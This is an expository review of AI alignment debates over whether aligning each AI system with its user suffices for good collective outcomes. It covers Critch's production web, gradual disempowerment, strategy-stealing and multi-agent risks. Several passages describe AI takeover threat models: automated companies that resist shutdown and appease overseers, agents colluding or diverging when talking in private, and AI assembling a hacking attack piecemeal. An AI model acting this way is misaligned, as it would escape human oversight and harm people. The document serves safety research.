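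Shah summarised Critch's production web story in his newsletter, alongside a similar story by Christiano. He wrote that each story depended on two failures, one of alignment and one of coordination, and would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less bad. Critch replied that he agreed. On this view, either better alignment or better coordination would probably prevent the disaster in Critch's story.

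### Handing the cooperation problem to the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, suggested in the same thread that cooperation might not be a separate problem.

Kosoy began by restating what Critch seemed to be arguing, which was that aligning an AI system makes it somewhat less capable. In a competitive environment, AI systems that can't cooperate will either go out of business or give up more and more alignment for capability, ending in catastrophe. Systems that can cooperate will make deals that let them all stay aligned. These deals are beneficial even in terms of capability, so companies will want cooperative AI once researchers know how to build it. Some regulation might still be necessary for anyone who irrationally prefers uncooperative AI, but it should be easy to promote.

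Kosoy thought this had merit but saw a weakness. If one-to-one alignment works, people can ask their uncooperative AI systems to design cooperative ones, so humans may not have to do that research first. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same.

The two-firm game shows why a small chance might be enough. Suppose an agent can rewrite itself to choose care if it can verify that its rival has made the same change, and haste otherwise. Both firms then get 3 if the rival has changed, and 1 if it hasn't, as they would have anyway. With a 5% chance that the rival has changed, the rewrite raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, at no risk. The agent needs the verification because, if it rewrote itself to be careful no matter what, it would get 0 against a hasty rival, and the small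 chance of meeting another careful agent wouldn't make up for that.

This is a strong form of the help-with-the-rest claim. If aligned AI could always solve the cooperation problem, and people always asked it to in time, this claim would be nearly the same as the guarantee claim. But Kosoy said only that it "seems plausible" that cooperation reduces to one-to-one alignment, and added that these questions definitely needed more research.

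Kosoy had also listed technical problems that might remain when there are many parties. Systems aligned with different users might end up in a situation that is worse for all of them than some alternative, though designers might be able to prevent this by how they build the systems. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI that is already in use, in which case it would have to be safe without being any less capable. Kosoy suspected that fully meeting this requirement was impossible, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. Aligning one system with several users was another problem, because someone has to decide how to balance their goals.

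Shulman also thought that aligned systems could do much of the technical work on cooperation once they were smart enough, which was one reason he doubted the value of doing it now. But he thought the more important coordination problems came earlier, among humans, while they were still developing the technology. Aligned AI couldn't help with those problems, such as a race to develop it, because it wouldn't exist yet.

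### Keeping a share of the future

Christiano's boldest remark in the thread was a reply to Critch's fear that organisations with no aim except to acquire more would outcompete those that also cared about people. He said that preserving human values requires giving up very little, so the pressures Critch described were "too weak to do anything before the end of time", unless one-to-one alignment turned out to be hard.

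Christiano gave an example with savings. If the average actor saves 99% of its income and you save only 95%, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. Your wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so your share falls by less than a third. Keeping humans safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy, and Christiano thought that taxes and war move wealth far faster than differences in saving do.

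If Christiano is right, aligned AI would remove nearly all of the danger that people who care about something besides growth will slowly be crowded out. His claim is about that scenario, and he didn't extend it to every effect of competition. He named a space race, insecure property rights and war between blocs as ways that competition could do harm, and he thought it was worth discussing treaties that humans or their aligned machines might arrange to avoid such wars.

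Christiano had already examined a related idea in detail in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, had argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, by symmetry the humans should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

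This works only if the strategy-stealing assumption is true, meaning that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Making money is easy to copy, since an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does and put the money in a different account. But if nobody knows how to align AI, humans can't copy the strategy of building a very smart AI, and Christiano considered this the most important way for the assumption to fail.

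The same essay lists ten ways besides misalignment that the assumption could fail, so solving alignment would not by itself guarantee that humans keep their 99% or that things go well.

| Possible failure | How it would work | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things from the present one | Much less worrying than other kinds of drift |
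| Institutions with their own agendas | Effective institutions are easier to build around some values than others | A real problem, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI that doesn't need people can threaten them with a plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on | Storing people and reviving them later would work, but almost certainly won't be necessary |
| Persuasion as fragility | Someone redirects an aligned AI by changing what its user wants | Isolation is a defence, but people may not accept the cost |
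| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into than others | More important than fragility, because it matters before powerful AI arrives |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an equal share | No strong view, but it could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Those who don't mind risking the world can use strategies that others can't | Probably not a big deal |
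| Easier coordination among AIs | Systems with explicit values form more efficient coalitions than humans do | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, where influence could work differently | Very strange, but no obvious reason for the assumption to fail |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things besides influencing the future | Probably small, though he wasn't confident |

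Some of these failures could substantially reduce human influence. If humans hold 99 units of resources and put only a tenth of them into influencing the future, while an AI puts in its single unit, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano added in the comments that even if researchers understand alignment, many people may not bother with it, and may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He thought this failure belonged on the list.

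The assumption is also about shares, so a group could keep its fair share even if the world were ruined. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because otherwise there would be some change that everyone preferred. He conceded that this wasn't obvious, because bargaining can fail. Wei Dai replied that it amounted to saying that coordination is easy, at least in the long run. In the two-firm game, both owners prefer mutual care but fail to achieve it.

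Wei Dai also worried that an AI that respects its user's errors would do worse than one that plans perfectly for its own ends, and that people might be unable to understand a subtle strategy, let alone copy it. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that gains flexible influence for its user and makes sure the user stays in control of it, not one that carries out instructions like "start a car company".

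Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for the places where it fails. In the comments he described it as something to assume for the purpose of an argument, for example to show that a certain alignment scheme would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Wei Dai pointed out that such an argument also needs the premise that a fair share of flexible influence is enough for an acceptable outcome. The assumption could serve as a premise in a case for the most-of-the-risk claim, but it isn't a forecast that aligned AI will make things go well.

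### One superintelligence that solves everything

The hope that advanced AI will solve the remaining problems is older than the term "intent alignment". In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) doubted that there was any problem a superintelligence couldn't solve "or at least help us solve". He had in mind disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also thought that superintelligence, if it came first, could help people avoid other threats to humanity's survival, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that building it as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk.

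Bostrom's is the broadest version here of the claim that aligned AI would help with the remaining problems. The words "or at least help" keep it from claiming that AI would solve them all. The superintelligence he wanted also has to be more than intent-aligned. Its top goal is "philanthropic", and he argued that at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. He warned of a superintelligence that serves only its creators, which could be perfectly intent-aligned. He also warned of a false utopia, in which people get what they asked for and irreversibly lose something essential.

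In 2003 Bostrom was also thinking mainly of a single system, quite possibly with no rivals. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, gave a reason to prefer that kind of world. A "singleton" is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top level. He argued that a good singleton would solve certain fundamental coordination problems that might be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at that level. His argument is a reason to doubt that a many-to-many world would go well just because each AI system served its own user.

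### Agents that bargain for everyone

Some recent optimists want to keep the many independent parties and make it easy for them to reach agreements. They build on the work of Ronald Coase, an economist who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining took little money or effort. Bargaining is usually harder than that, because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate terms and enforce the result. Economists call these burdens "transaction costs".

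In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and constantly negotiates for them. If your child has asthma, your agent puts a price on diesel fumes on your street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

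Krier also proposed a way to deal with a resident who demands an absurd sum to let a building project go ahead. Homeowners would privately enter the lowest price they'd accept, and software would combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would get the same price, so exaggerating wouldn't bring in more money and might make the deal fail.

The proposal applies directly to the two-firm game, which assumed that the firms couldn't make a binding agreement. Suppose each firm's agent puts a deposit of 3 into an automatic escrow, which the firm loses if it is hasty. A hasty firm now gets 5 − 3 = 2 against a careful rival, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a hasty rival it gets 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Care is better in both cases, so both firms are careful and get 3. The agents can now make binding promises, but they are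 no better aligned than before.

Krier thinks that such promises need a state to enforce them. If a company's agent agrees to pay for clean air and the company then refuses, a court must be able to make it pay. But he adds that those who run the state can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce that promise. He hopes that public records and automated auditing will make abuse riskier. Shulman's great powers have the same problem, since there is no court above them.

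Krier also calls his vision "not a panacea" and accepts that agents can do little to stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, because that person doesn't want to bargain. Someone also has to decide who starts with which rights, because that determines whether the factory pays residents to accept its pollution or they pay it not to pollute. Krier leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics.

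Krier's agents must also obey the law first, then their provider's terms, and they serve the user only within those limits. They would therefore refuse to help a user commit fraud, whereas an agent that only tried to do what its user wanted would help.

Krier was even more cautious in a later interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, on Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast. He said that negotiating at scale for very little money was "a big assumption". He described the essay as mostly aspirational and said he hadn't really thought about timelines. He thought agents that rearrange meetings were possible within a couple of years, but that bargaining over noise between neighbours would take longer, because local councils would have to adopt the technology and people would have to accept it as legitimate.

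Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a similar vision, in which AI agents act as people's "faithful representatives", keep adjusting to their preferences, and cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them. It states that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs. This isn't wholly independent support for Krier, who thanked Alex Obadia for comments on his essay. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, makes a narrower case. It also predicts that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, but it is about digital markets, and it says the results depend on how capable the agents are and whether they work within one platform or across several.

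These are all versions of the help-with-the-rest claim. They explain how agreements might work in more detail than Kosoy or Shulman do, but mostly for everyday conflicts over things like noise, traffic and pollution. Krier hopes the same methods might one day help with disputes between states. For catastrophic risks he relies mainly on governments, with AI making them more effective.

### No explicit guarantee

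None of these people claims that intent-aligning every AI system would guarantee a good collective outcome. Shulman makes the strongest claim about how much of the danger alignment would remove, and Kosoy about whether aligned AI could solve the cooperation problem, but both leave room for failure.

This sample is small, and much of it comes from one circle of researchers who read and answer each other's posts. It omits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an obvious place to look for a claim about what controlling a superintelligence would make possible, and AI companies' official statements from 2023 to 2026. Either could contain an explicit guarantee, as could unrecorded talks and conversations.

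## The critics who say alignment is not enough, and whom they were answering

Critics of the guarantee claim had good reason to quote someone who held it, so their texts are another place to look for its supporters. Several critics spell out the view they oppose, but they rarely name anyone who holds it, and the view is sometimes much weaker than the guarantee claim.

### Delegating to many systems at once

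Critch and Krueger set out the criticism at length in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in June 2020, five months before Critch's post on research areas. They describe people as delegating to AI systems, which means giving one or more systems responsibility for something people want done. To delegate well, people have to understand a system, instruct it, and be able to control it if something goes wrong. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to her employee, Bob. It's a good start if Bob wants to do what Alice intends, but he can still fail badly. Alice also needs to know what he can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building pass.

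Critch and Krueger preferred "delegation" to "alignment" because the word still makes sense when there are several people or several systems. It's fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for it to be aligned with five people who disagree. It's also unclear whether a group of systems counts as "aligned" if each serves its own user, or only if their combined effect is good. They therefore distinguish four cases, giving the number of humans first: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. An institution counts as a single human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

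They argue that single/single delegation won't last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. The world then has many people and many powerful systems, even if the engineers planned for only one of each.

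Harm can then come from side effects that no user wanted. In one of their scenarios, idealistic people set up automated companies to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Other automated companies go into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until together they can sustain an economy without humans. People lose the influence they had through trade, and the companies' waste and use of resources threaten the conditions that humans need to live. Those conditions are narrow, since people need breathable air, liquid water and complicated food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. In the two-firm game, the owners only hurt each other. Here the damage also falls on people who own nothing and took no part in any of the trades. (Critch's production web story of 2021 has the same shape.)

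Critch and Krueger call such an economy "misaligned", by which they mean that it leaves the human species unable to survive. Each company's AI could still be trying to do exactly what its owner wants. A reader who knows only Christiano's definition could easily think they mean that the AIs disobey their owners.

They also thought that progress on single/single delegation could make things worse, even though it would help researchers who later study the harder cases. A breakthrough might lead companies to release several powerful systems for different customers before anyone has worked out how those systems will affect one another. It might also make competing developers more willing to risk deploying.

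They still called alignment "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into human society. They opposed the "optimistic view" that people who have safe single/single systems will manage to coordinate their use by non-technical means. On that view, there is therefore "no pressing existential need to develop multi/multi delegation solutions" before very powerful systems arrive.

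Critch and Krueger cited nobody who held the optimistic view, but they gave evidence for it. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy. As evidence against it, they mentioned the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, caused by competing firms' trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which generals' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas. They declined to predict which view would prove right, and concluded only that it was wise to think about the technical problems before the world became unstable enough to need the solutions.

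The optimistic view is that aligned systems will still leave a coordination problem, but people can solve it without new technical research. This differs from the guarantee claim, since a problem remains to be solved. Shah took a similar position six months later, when he expressed trust in existing institutions. The optimistic view is closest to the priority claim, because it concerns what technical researchers should work on in advance.

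### Two words that people used interchangeably

In a November 2020 post, Critch complained that a number of blogs seemed to treat "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms, and gave as examples LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many people post. In making this complaint, Critch named no person and quoted no one saying that alignment would be enough.

Loose usage is weak evidence of belief. A charity might use "vaccination" and "child health" almost interchangeably without thinking that vaccinated children never fall ill. Critch didn't claim that the bloggers believed that alignment guarantees good outcomes. He called the usage a mistake "at least when it comes to guiding technical work", and added that many people who think about alignment, himself included, see it as a stepping stone to safety for society as a whole. He worried that they would not get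 beyond alignment. He wrote that most researchers who make AI more capable also think of their work as a step towards safe and useful products, and that for years they had not looked far enough ahead.

Readers on the Alignment Forum didn't defend treating alignment and existential safety as the same thing. One strongly agreed that separate terms were useful. Another thought that nobody could safely build powerful AI without solving alignment, but still described alignment as necessary but not sufficient for existential safety.

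Critch stated his positive case most clearly in a reply to Christiano in the discussion under the post. He compared giving everyone an AI system that serves them to "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency. He held that this doesn't automatically make society healthier or better able to survive, and that it might just bring a destructive outcome closer. For example, if both sides in a bitter lawsuit get better lawyers, each side is better served, but the dispute may last longer and cost them both more.

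Better lawyers for each side won't help with that, and Critch likewise didn't think the answer was to align AI systems even more closely with their users. He wanted to build systems that fit into society, which requires a certain structure as well as the right objective. Outsiders should be able to see what the system is doing and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours, which adds political instability and competitive pressure.

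Part of his concern was that small harms can add up even if no single action looks like a failure. If AI systems perform some operation a million times, and society can absorb 100 units of damage, each operation has to cause less than 0.0001 units on average. (Critch's own figure is ten times smaller, which looks like a slip.) A system that serves only its user's interests has little reason to stay under that limit, because almost all of the damage falls on other people.

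Critch also conceded that an extremely well-aligned AI that could modify itself might see that its user would be better off if it fitted into society, and change itself accordingly. This is a strong version of the claim that aligned AI would help solve the remaining problems. He preferred not to rely on it. He thought people would need to build AI systems that fit into society from the start to get existential risk below about 3% or 1%. He also said that the largest single share of his probability of existential failure came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

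That last statement conflicts with both the guarantee claim and the most-of-the-risk claim. But it is an estimate, and the argument about individual agency doesn't establish it. The argument shows that serving every user better *can* leave society worse off. How often that would happen depends on how well institutions, bargaining and the AI systems limit the conflicts.

### When AI is aligned with the wrong people

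Kosoy replied to the same post by restating its thesis in terms of three kinds of progress. AI can become more capable. People can learn to align one system with one user, which Kosoy called "atomic" alignment. They can also learn to align all the AI systems taken together with society as a whole, which Kosoy called "social" alignment. There are roughly three outcomes, depending on which kinds of progress keep up:

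- **Outcome A:** Atomic alignment falls behind capability. AI serves no user at all, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
- **Outcome B:** Atomic alignment keeps up, but social alignment doesn't. AI is aligned with a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it. Wars between factions are also a danger.
- **Outcome C:** Both keep up, and the future is good for everyone.

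Kosoy thought that C was better than B and that B was arguably better than A, although some versions of B could be worse.

The route to outcome C depends on how much more power people get by spending more on AI. If heavy spending brings a disproportionate advantage, one system may end up with all the power. That system would have to be democratic by design, or people would need a very secure way to control who can use it. If heavy spending brings little advantage, ordinary people's AI systems may together be as powerful as those of companies and governments. Nobody would then have to align one system with many users, but the systems would still have to coordinate well.

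Kosoy was most pessimistic about the case in between, with many powerful systems but far fewer systems than people. Companies and governments would use their capital to gain power until everybody else became irrelevant. Kosoy thought only regulation could prevent this, and compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence.

Outcome B is a failure because some people get exactly what they want, whereas in the automated economy in ARCHES, perhaps nobody does. It refutes the guarantee claim if a good outcome has to be fair, but it is a weaker objection to a version of the claim that concerns only survival. Another commenter doubted that Critch had this outcome in mind, and suspected that he was more worried about failures in which everyone loses. Kosoy wasn't answering a believer in the guarantee claim either, and was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the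 main focus.

In a 2024 post called *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, argued that a struggle for power could threaten survival as well. He expected people who solve alignment to build AI that follows orders. If many groups get such systems, and the systems can improve themselves, then in his view whoever attacks first will probably win. The owners face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a single vicious owner is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone else. This is close to the exception Shulman had made for small actors.

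### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most detailed of the later cases in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and it doesn't require anyone to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Firms pay people because they need their work, and people's spending gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what firms produce.

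States depend on people too. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and a government with human soldiers and police has to worry that they'll refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could ignore its citizens even more easily.

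Competition drives the change. Companies that keep humans in charge of every decision will lose ground to companies that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states. It's also hard to use one institution to protect people from another. If the state shares out the profits of AI among people who no longer have jobs, they come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them. At best, people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions. At worst, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

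Intent alignment doesn't stop this process, and may speed it up. An AI that replaces a company's staff because the owner wants lower costs is doing what the owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues write that the process can happen while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

In their summary, they say that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", but they cite nobody who thinks they are. They name other writers mostly to draw a different contrast, with discussions of AI risk that they say have focused on deliberate misuse and on sudden takeovers by misaligned systems. For takeovers, they cite Joe Carlsmith and others. They present Christiano as a partial ally because he argues that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, though a reader pointed out that the essay they cite also includes a scenario of sudden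 disempowerment. Shulman, an obvious candidate for an opponent, is among the people they thank for conversations and feedback.

Kulveit and colleagues also quote a more recent estimate by Critch, who had said 10% or more in 2021. By 2024 he saw an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, with four fifths of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. If he's right, the most-of-the-risk claim is hard to defend, unless aligned AI would prevent much of this loss of control.

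### A named opponent, after publication

The paper didn't name an opponent, but one of its readers, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, took the opposing view. He doubted that such a failure was plausible if people could align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost, and referred to earlier arguments by Christiano and Kosoy. Later in the discussion, he wrote that if one-to-one alignment is solved, "this problem won't be existential". Greenblatt was explicitly making a scenario claim about gradual disempowerment.

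Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on a treaty. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power. They can ask their AI systems what a proposed arrangement will lead to, and choose another if the answer is that they'll lose control. They can let AI make every business decision and still decide how to spend the profits. Keeping everyone else alive would also be cheap, because feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of GDP today, and that share would shrink as the economy grew.

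Greenblatt's claim is narrower than it may sound, because he did not believe that alignment guarantees a good outcome. He worried about people using AI to grab power, and found it pretty plausible that, even leaving misalignment aside, conflict would kill more than half of humanity during the transition. This would be "obviously very bad", but it would not be the total disempowerment that the paper describes, because some humans would still be in control.

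One of the paper's authors called the objection a good one and agreed that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough. For this author, the main question was how much people would have to sacrifice to avoid a race to the bottom. Things might be fine if the sacrifice was small, but people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it was large.

Another participant tried to show how the trap works with two groups, each with its own AI. One group asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing but insists that its human members stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be the first, and its humans will no longer be in control. Greenblatt asked why only one group should survive, and thought the real disagreement was over whether keeping humans in control puts a group at a one-time disadvantage or a continuing one.

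A one-time loss matters much less than one that recurs every year. Suppose the groups start out equal and the careful group loses 10% of its resources once by insisting on human control. It then has 0.9 units for each of the other group's, or about 47% of the total, and it can keep that share. If it instead falls behind by a further 10% every year, after 20 years it has 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 units, for each of the other group's. Its share is then about 11% and still falling.

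The paper's defenders also questioned whom the AI would be aligned with. Companies and governments build and use most AI systems, and these institutions may serve people much less well than they seem to. Even chief executives and prime ministers often have to do what their organisations require. On this view, every AI system could faithfully serve its operator, yet hardly any would serve a human being. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that powerful people would let their organisations mislead them without ever asking an AI for advice.

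Other readers had different doubts about the story. One wanted a concrete scenario, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in power rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose influence. If unemployment and political upheaval slowed AI development, the process might stall before it became irreversible.

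*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions over to AI would be bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on all counts and increase people's effective control over events, so it might be a grave mistake not to hand over. The reply also guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That would make gradual disempowerment less of a concern, but it gives little support to the claim that intent alignment removes most of the risk, because intent-aligned AI can also bring about extreme concentration of power.

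By contrast, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* doubts that good advice would be enough. Governments have a scientific consensus and detailed warnings about climate change, but they still haven't done enough about it. AI could make this worse by giving people who benefit from delay better tools for influencing the public. Shulman had rejected the comparison with climate change for disasters that would kill the leaders themselves. The comparison fits a gradual loss of influence better, because at no point would it frighten leaders in the same way.

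### From single systems to institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) denies the guarantee claim almost word for word. It begins by saying that aligning individual AI systems with the intentions of their operators or users cannot guarantee good outcomes for society. Its introduction cites four works in support of this and nobody who disagrees. The paper presents this as a "simple observation" from which a growing field starts, and spends most of its length on what to do about it.

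Their main example is a social media feed. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The platform measures this as daily active users, advertisers as ad views, and investors as quarterly revenue. The system that recommends posts does what the company wants, and the company does what the market rewards, but everyone has lost track of what the user cared about. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would let AI systems and institutions distinguish what people value from passing preferences, addictions and social pressure.

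The number of parties is only part of the problem in this example. Even if there were only one platform, its AI could be perfectly aligned with the company's intentions and still fail the people who use it. The word "user" obscures this, because the person scrolling through the feed isn't the one whose intentions the system follows.

By 2026, critics were citing one another to argue that alignment is not enough. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* cites Edelman and colleagues in support of its version of the argument. It criticizes the "alignment research program" in general and repeats another paper's call for the field to move from aligning one system with one person to aligning institutions.

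Better coordination isn't enough either. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that the alignment of a group of AI agents depends on the institutions that govern them as well as on the individual agents. It adds that institutions which make a group more capable don't necessarily point it towards desirable purposes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, warns that agents can fail to cooperate even when they want the same thing, come into conflict because they want different things, or collude at other people's expense. If the two racing firms can make agreements, they could agree to raise prices as well as to be careful.

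### Experiments with groups of agents

Großmann collects several recent experiments that seem to show alignment breaking down when agents interact. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, using models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations were better at reaching business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative objective and found that letting them talk in private could lead them to pursue conflicting goals. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially altered a group's decisions.

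These experiments are good reasons to test groups of agents as well as single agents, but they don't show what happens when every system is intent-aligned. Großmann acknowledges that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiment with organisations is also hard to interpret in terms of intent alignment, because if the owner wants to reach a business goal, a team that does so more effectively may be serving its owner better even as it behaves less ethically.

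Großmann's hypothetical cases are more relevant. A small hacking group wants to break into an unfamiliar system and would normally give up. An AI explains how the system works, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each piece of help is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack feasible. Similarly, many public bodies can cope with comments and applications only because these take people time to write. If AI systems help everyone write hundreds of them, those bodies can no longer cope, even though nobody intended that.

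### The one critic who quotes an opponent

Unlike the other critics, Großmann also quotes an opponent, MIRI, which called in a 2026 statement for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann takes this to mean that people can solve alignment once and for all, and that development can then safely resume.

The quotation supports a weaker conclusion. MIRI says that people should not continue before they have solved alignment, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could go wrong afterwards.

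If MIRI's statement uses "alignment" in Yudkowsky's broad sense, solving alignment covers far more than getting each system to do what its user wants. An argument that intent alignment is insufficient would then not address MIRI's position. Großmann's other arguments, that alignment has no single fixed target and that nobody can fully verify it, would still apply.

Großmann also quotes Anthropic, an AI company, agreeing with the critics. It wrote in January 2026 that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". The company may have said something different elsewhere, but this statement directly contradicts the idea that one-to-one alignment automatically produces cooperation.

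### The targets side by side

The table lists only the people or groups that each critic names as holding the view in the passage where the critic states it. A criticism "defeats" a claim here if the claim can't be true once we accept the critic's scenario or argument.

| Critic | View opposed | Named holder | Claims defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | People with safe single/single systems can coordinate by non-technical means, so technical work on many-to-many settings can wait | None | Guarantee claim. They also give reasons to doubt the priority claim |
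| Critch, 2020 | "Alignment" and "existential safety" mean nearly the same thing | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but no person | Guarantee claim. His estimate of where the danger lies contradicts the most-of-the-risk claim but doesn't refute it |
| Kosoy, 2020 | None; the comment restates Critch's thesis | None | Guarantee claim, if a good outcome has to be fair |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is sufficient | None; Greenblatt defended a related scenario claim afterwards | Guarantee claim, and the scenario claim about gradual disempowerment if their mechanism works |
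| Edelman and colleagues, 2025 | Aligning individual systems guarantees good outcomes for society | None | Guarantee claim |
| *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, 2026 | It is enough to specify how an individual system should behave | The "alignment research program" in general | Guarantee claim |
| Großmann, 2026 | People can solve alignment once and for all, and then safely resume AI development | MIRI, whose statement doesn't say that alignment is enough | Guarantee claim |

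## Whether bad collective outcomes with aligned AI are really alignment failures

Greenblatt's reply to the gradual disempowerment paper resembles one Christiano made four years earlier. In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post that contains the production web story. ("Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one.) Christiano didn't see how the story could happen if the machines were aligned, and the two argued about it in the comments almost decision by decision. Fixing a definition of "aligned" ends only part of their dispute, so they disagreed about more than the word.

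### The production web

The story begins with an algorithm that lets software manage companies. The software reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated construction, materials and utility companies start trading mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company then automates engineering too, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages, and together the companies can run without outside help.

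At first people have few complaints, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they need. Antitrust law offers no remedy, because it requires harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Humanity dies as farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

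Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or lose importance. In a much faster version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the Earth with self-copying factories in their second year.

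The ending is always the same. It results from what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead along the way, but the group still arrives. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. A company that hesitates to automate loses business to one that doesn't, so it makes little difference which company automates first.

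Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough to stop such a process, and may even be harder than changing the structure of society. He says the disaster can be explained by what the agents did or by competitive pressure, just as a body can be described in terms of chemistry or biology. The first explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He calls both valuable and "arguably necessary".

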